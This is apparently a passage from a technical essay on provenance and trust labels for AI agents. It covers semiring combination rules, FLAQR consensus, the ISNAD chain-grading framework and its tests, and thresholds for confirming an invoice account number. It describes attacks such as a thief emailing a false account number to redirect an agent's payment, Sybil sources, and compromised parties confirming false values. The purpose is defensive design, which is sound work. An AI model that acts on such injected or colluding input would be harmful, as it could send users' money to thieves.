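The answer "cat, grey" follows from the two notes about mice, and also from the two notes about rats. Tannen multiplies the confidence values within each pair and takes the higher product, which gives max(0.9 × 0.6, 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.72. Taking the minimum within each pair and then the maximum across pairs gives max(min(0.9, 0.6), min(0.9, 0.8)) = 0.8. The lowest-trust rule, applied to all four notes as a single list, would give 0.6 because of the weak note about mice, although the notes about rats are enough to reach the answer.

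A plain list of inputs doesn't show which of them are enough on their own. In an example from Green and colleagues, two answers both list the rows r and s, but the first can be derived from s alone and the second from r alone. Suppose r has a trust value of 0.1 and s has 0.9. Taking the minimum over inputs used together and the maximum over alternative derivations gives the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.1, while taking the lowest value on the list gives both 0.1.

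The operations for joint use and for alternatives must form a commutative semiring. Each must give the same result in any order and grouping, and joint use must distribute over alternatives, as multiplication does over addition. In joint use, a label of 1 leaves the other label unchanged, and a label of 0 makes the result 0. Green and colleagues show that a system needs these laws for the usual ways of rewriting a query to leave its labels unchanged. The minimum for joint use and the maximum for alternatives satisfy them. The mean doesn't work for joint use because it combines 1.0 and 0.1 into 0.55 instead of 0.1, and because its result depends on how the labels are grouped.

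For secrecy labels, the minimum and maximum swap roles. Each route to a result is as secret as its most secret input, and the result takes the label of its least secret route. In Tannen's example, the result "cat, grey" can be reached through rats or through mice. It is only confidential if the route through rats uses nothing above confidential, even if the route through mice needs a top-secret note.

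A database engine can do this bookkeeping because it tracks which rows it joined. Nobody knows which inputs a model call used to produce its output, so an agent needs ordinary code to make the comparison. The code could search the supplier register for the account number given in the email and, if the number is listed under the right supplier, pass on the register's copy with its label of 0.9.

Taking the maximum doesn't raise trust when sources agree, since three sources at 0.9 still give 0.9. A system that does raise trust for agreement has to track whether the sources share an input. Suppose the register and the contract both copied the account number faithfully from one form, which is right with probability 0.9. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 that at least one is right. The true figure is 0.9, because both are wrong whenever the form is. In the notation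 of Green and colleagues, the support is form × register + form × contract, where the shared form appears in both terms.

### Requiring a match or accepting either source

*Applying consensus and replication securely with FLAQR* (Mondal, Algehed and Arden, 2022) addresses the same problem for a value that several computers supply. Suppose a program asks two computers, Alice and Bob, for an account balance, and releases the balance only if their answers match. The released balance has more integrity than an answer from either computer alone, because neither can choose it without the other. But either can block the release by giving a different answer or none.

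A program that accepts an answer from either of two computers keeps working when one fails. But the result has less integrity than an answer from a particular computer, because whichever one responds controls it. With a third computer, the program can require any two answers to match, so it keeps working even if one computer fails or returns a false answer.

This is consistent with using the maximum for alternatives. A semiring label records the best support for an answer that is already fixed, but when a program accepts either source, the one that will supply the value isn't known in advance. If the payment tool took the account number from the register, or from the email whenever the register was offline, it would have to give the number a trust label of 0.1. Otherwise a thief could email a false account number and wait for the register to go offline.

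Small errors in the comparison can also undo the protection. Mondal and colleagues show that if a programmer types Bob's name instead of Carol's in one line, the program compares Bob's answer with itself. Bob can then set the balance even when Alice and Carol agree on a different one.

### Chains of transmitters in the ISNAD framework

Hadith scholars have long faced a version of this problem. They assess reports about the Prophet Muhammad that passed from one narrator to the next, sometimes through several separate chains. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies their method to knowledge bases that AI agents compile. The framework is called ISNAD, after the Arabic word for a chain of transmission.

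A narrator in ISNAD is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a textbook, a particular version of a program that extracts text from PDFs, or a model. Each narrator has a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject area, except that a new version of a model starts without a grade. A chain of narrators gets the lowest grade among them, and a chain with a missing step can't rank above weak.

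Raja refines this version of the lowest-trust rule. Extracting or shortening a text can only lose information, so a later step can't make up for a bad extraction. A model that writes a new text may use what it learned in training to repair an earlier error, but it may also replace a correct statement with a wrong one. ISNAD therefore always lets such a step lower the chain's grade, but lets it raise the grade only if other evidence supports the repair, and no higher than the model's own grade.

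The other refinement applies when a text passes through the same lossy step twice. If a program garbles 10% of the statements it handles, and the two passes fail independently, about 81% come through intact. The minimum doesn't fall after the second pass, because it counts the program's grade only once. This correctly reflects who could have tampered with the text, since the second pass involves nobody new, but it overstates the text's accuracy. Raja says the second pass should count against the chain, but the published code only records the repetition.

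Agreement can raise a claim's grade only if the supporting chains share no narrators and at least one meets a minimum grade. The result can't exceed the grade of a sound chain. Raja traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which states that as the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right, provided each voter is right more than half the time.

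A separate check compares the claim's content with the knowledge base. In Raja's example, a claim that a photon's momentum is *h*/λ conflicts with a page that gives momentum as *mv*. The system holds the claim for a reviewer, who sees that each formula is right in its own field and notes this on both pages. Even a claim with a reliable chain goes to a reviewer if it contradicts the knowledge base. If a chain contains a rejected narrator, the system refuses the claim, however plausible it is.

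### The test on 20,000 textbook claims

Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and corrupted some of them, for example by swapping digits or flipping signs. Four narrators had different fault rates. The system used 30% of the claims to grade the narrators and the rest for the test.

| Narrator | Fault rate | Grade the system gave |
|---|---|---|
| Current text extractor | 1% | reliable |
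| Good processing model | 2% | acceptable |
| Weak processing model | 15% | rejected in 49 of 50 cases |
| Old text extractor | 18% | none |

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chains contained a rejected narrator (29% of the test set), which shows that the code follows its rule. Assigning the grades was a harder test, and the system failed to grade the worst of the four narrators, the old extractor. An ungraded narrator can therefore be the most dangerous one in the system. Raja explains that the old extractor never handled enough claims in any subject to earn a grade, but this is hard to reconcile with the test's design, which assigned extractor versions to claims uniformly at random.

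ISNAD served users no corrupted claims, but it served very few claims. Raja wanted to compare its error rate with a simpler system's when both served the same share of claims, from 20% upwards. ISNAD never served more than 4.8% of claims in that comparison, so Raja reports it as inconclusive. In separate runs with different grading thresholds, ISNAD served between 7.1% and 10.0% of claims, but with the looser thresholds it could not recover any of the four grades correctly.

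The bottleneck was the content check, which mostly compared words and was inconclusive on ordinary prose. The system then sent many claims to human reviewers, who had time to get to only some of them.

The simpler system, which chose claims by a model's confidence, was also a poor baseline for comparison. Its confidence scores came from surface features of the text as it was before Raja added the errors, so the scores couldn't have helped find those errors. Raja calls this result inconclusive too, and it doesn't show how well a model's real confidence would predict errors.

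The 20,000 claims contained too few overlaps to test agreement, so Raja used other texts. The system raised the grade in all 603 pairs of matching statements from the English and Simple English Wikipedias, and in all 104 pairs from two physics textbooks. It also correctly refused to raise the grade in eight control cases, such as chains that shared a model family, but these covered only the Wikipedia material. In each pair, Raja had labelled one chain weak by hand, although its source was good. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure whether the claims it upgrades are more often true.

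### Why independence is hard to establish

Two websites with different names and addresses may carry the same article. Two agents that use the same model may read different pages and misread them in the same way. One person can also run a dozen sites that praise each other's accuracy. Security researchers call the use of many false identities by one party a Sybil attack.

A little copying removes much of the benefit of agreement. Take the three sources that are each right 90% of the time, and suppose that with probability c all three copied a single origin that is also right 90% of the time. The majority is then wrong with probability

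0.1c + 0.028(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, the error is 0.064, more than twice the figure for independent sources. Adding more sources can shrink the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the error never falls below 0.05. If the sources always copy, adding more doesn't reduce the error at all.

Hadith scholars looked for narrators shared by apparently separate chains, and treated a shared narrator as a reason to doubt that the chains were independent. ISNAD's code checks whether two chains share a narrator, a model family or an upstream source, but it would still accept two chains that share some other cause of error. Raja also notes that it can't detect when two sources each repeat the same widely believed mistake.

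Even the sources used for testing may not be independent. People often write Simple English Wikipedia articles by simplifying the English ones, so Raja regards the Wikipedia test as a check on the mechanism more than on independence. For the physics test, Raja left out two volumes of a textbook because they shared authors with the first.

A company's supplier register and accounts records may look independent even if a clerk filled in both from the same email. Louck therefore counts two trusted parties as independent only if they have different cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and don't draw on the same upstream data. An internal register and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one vendor could not.

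Louck tested this definition on three models by letting an attacker take over trusted parties and use them to confirm a false value. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Parties the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Simple count | Count by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
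| Two in separate domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Counting by domain stops an attacker who breaks into one vendor from being counted twice. It doesn't help when someone controls as many separate domains as the rule requires. The monitor also has to know the true domains. If two services buy their data from the same company and the monitor doesn't know it, they would still count as separate sources.

### Permission to act

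For consequential actions, Louck's rule gives untrusted items no weight. Even a small weight would be unsafe, because it is easy to send many messages. If each outside email counted as a tenth of a confirmation, 20 emails would count as two confirmations.

The new account number in the invoice example therefore needs either confirmation from two independent trusted parties or the user's approval. For example, the bank's service might report that the account belongs to the supplier, and an employee in purchasing might call the supplier on a phone number already on file and enter the confirmed account number in the register. If the employee only copied the account number from the email, the register entry is not independent confirmation.

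Louck compares this form of endorsement with separation of duty, an older security principle that divides a sensitive transaction between people so that nobody can complete it alone. Similar thresholds can control who sees data. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) describes earlier work in which several parties had to take part before a system disclosed protected personal data.

The confirmations cover only the account number. The payment also needs a valid decision to pay and the right sum, so the system still has to take the lowest label across all three. If the confirmed number gets a label of 0.9 and the user's instruction supplied the rest at 1.0, the request gets 0.9 and passes the payment tool's floor of 0.6. If the sum came only from the email, the request stays at 0.1, no matter how many banks have confirmed the account.

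Requiring more confirmations gives more protection but makes more work. In Louck's tests with one to four available confirmations, a legitimate action ran automatically if it had at least the required number, and otherwise needed the user's approval. Louck recommends two confirmations for routine, reversible actions, more for large payments or changes to permissions, and the user's approval for the most dangerous actions. How often a company has two independent trusted sources for a new account number is unknown.

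ISNAD is more lenient, since one chain that meets the minimum grade can be enough to raise the grade of a weaker one. That may be reasonable for a knowledge base, where a person can later correct a wrong page. But the framework isn't designed to defend against agents that collude, so a grade raised this way shouldn't be used to authorize a payment.

### Estimating what is true

When the user only wants to know what is probably true, such as whether a supplier usually delivers on time, the system has good reason to use many imperfect sources, including outside ones, and to weight them by their past accuracy. An average is often the right way to combine them.

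Subjective logic is a method for such estimates that keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence on both sides. van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, represent an opinion by the belief b in each possible answer, the uncertainty u, and a base rate a, which is the probability the system would assume without evidence. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, and the estimated probability of an answer is

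P = b + a × u.

Opinions can be calculated from counts of observations. With r observations in favour of an answer, n observations in total and the usual starting weight of 2, belief is r / (n + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (n + 2). Suppose purchasing has recorded ten deliveries, eight of them on time, and the base rate is 0.5. Purchasing's belief that the supplier is punctual is 8/12, or 0.667, its uncertainty is 0.167, and the estimated probability is 0.75.

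The warehouse has also recorded eight punctual deliveries and two late ones. How to combine the two opinions depends on whether these are the same ten deliveries:

| Method | On time | Late | Uncertainty | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion, which adds the evidence | 16 | 4 | 0.091 | 0.773 |
| Averaging fusion, which averages it | 8 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.75 |

*Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) recommends cumulative fusion when observers have independent evidence, such as observations from periods that don't overlap. If both departments saw the same deliveries, adding their totals would count each delivery twice, so averaging is better. Independence therefore matters for estimates too, though a mistake about it here produces a wrong number rather than a payment to a thief.

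A plain average gives a source with no evidence as much weight as any other. If the warehouse had no records, averaging would halve the purchasing department's evidence and lower the estimate to 0.714. Weighted fusion weights each opinion by its confidence, so the empty opinion has no effect and the estimate stays at 0.75. Van der Heijden and colleagues also define these methods for any number of sources at once, because combining opinions two at a time can give different results depending on the grouping.

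None of these estimates should serve as a trust label. Suppose ten emails give the same new account number and the system counts each as an independent observation. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the number is right, calculated with subjective logic, is 11/12, or about 0.917. If the payment tool compared that figure with its floor of 0.6, it would pay, even if one person had written all ten emails.

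A system can safely use estimates to hold back an action. If the bank and the register both confirm an account but other evidence suggests that the supplier closed it last month, the system can hold the payment and ask somebody to check. An outsider could abuse this to delay a payment, but not to redirect one.
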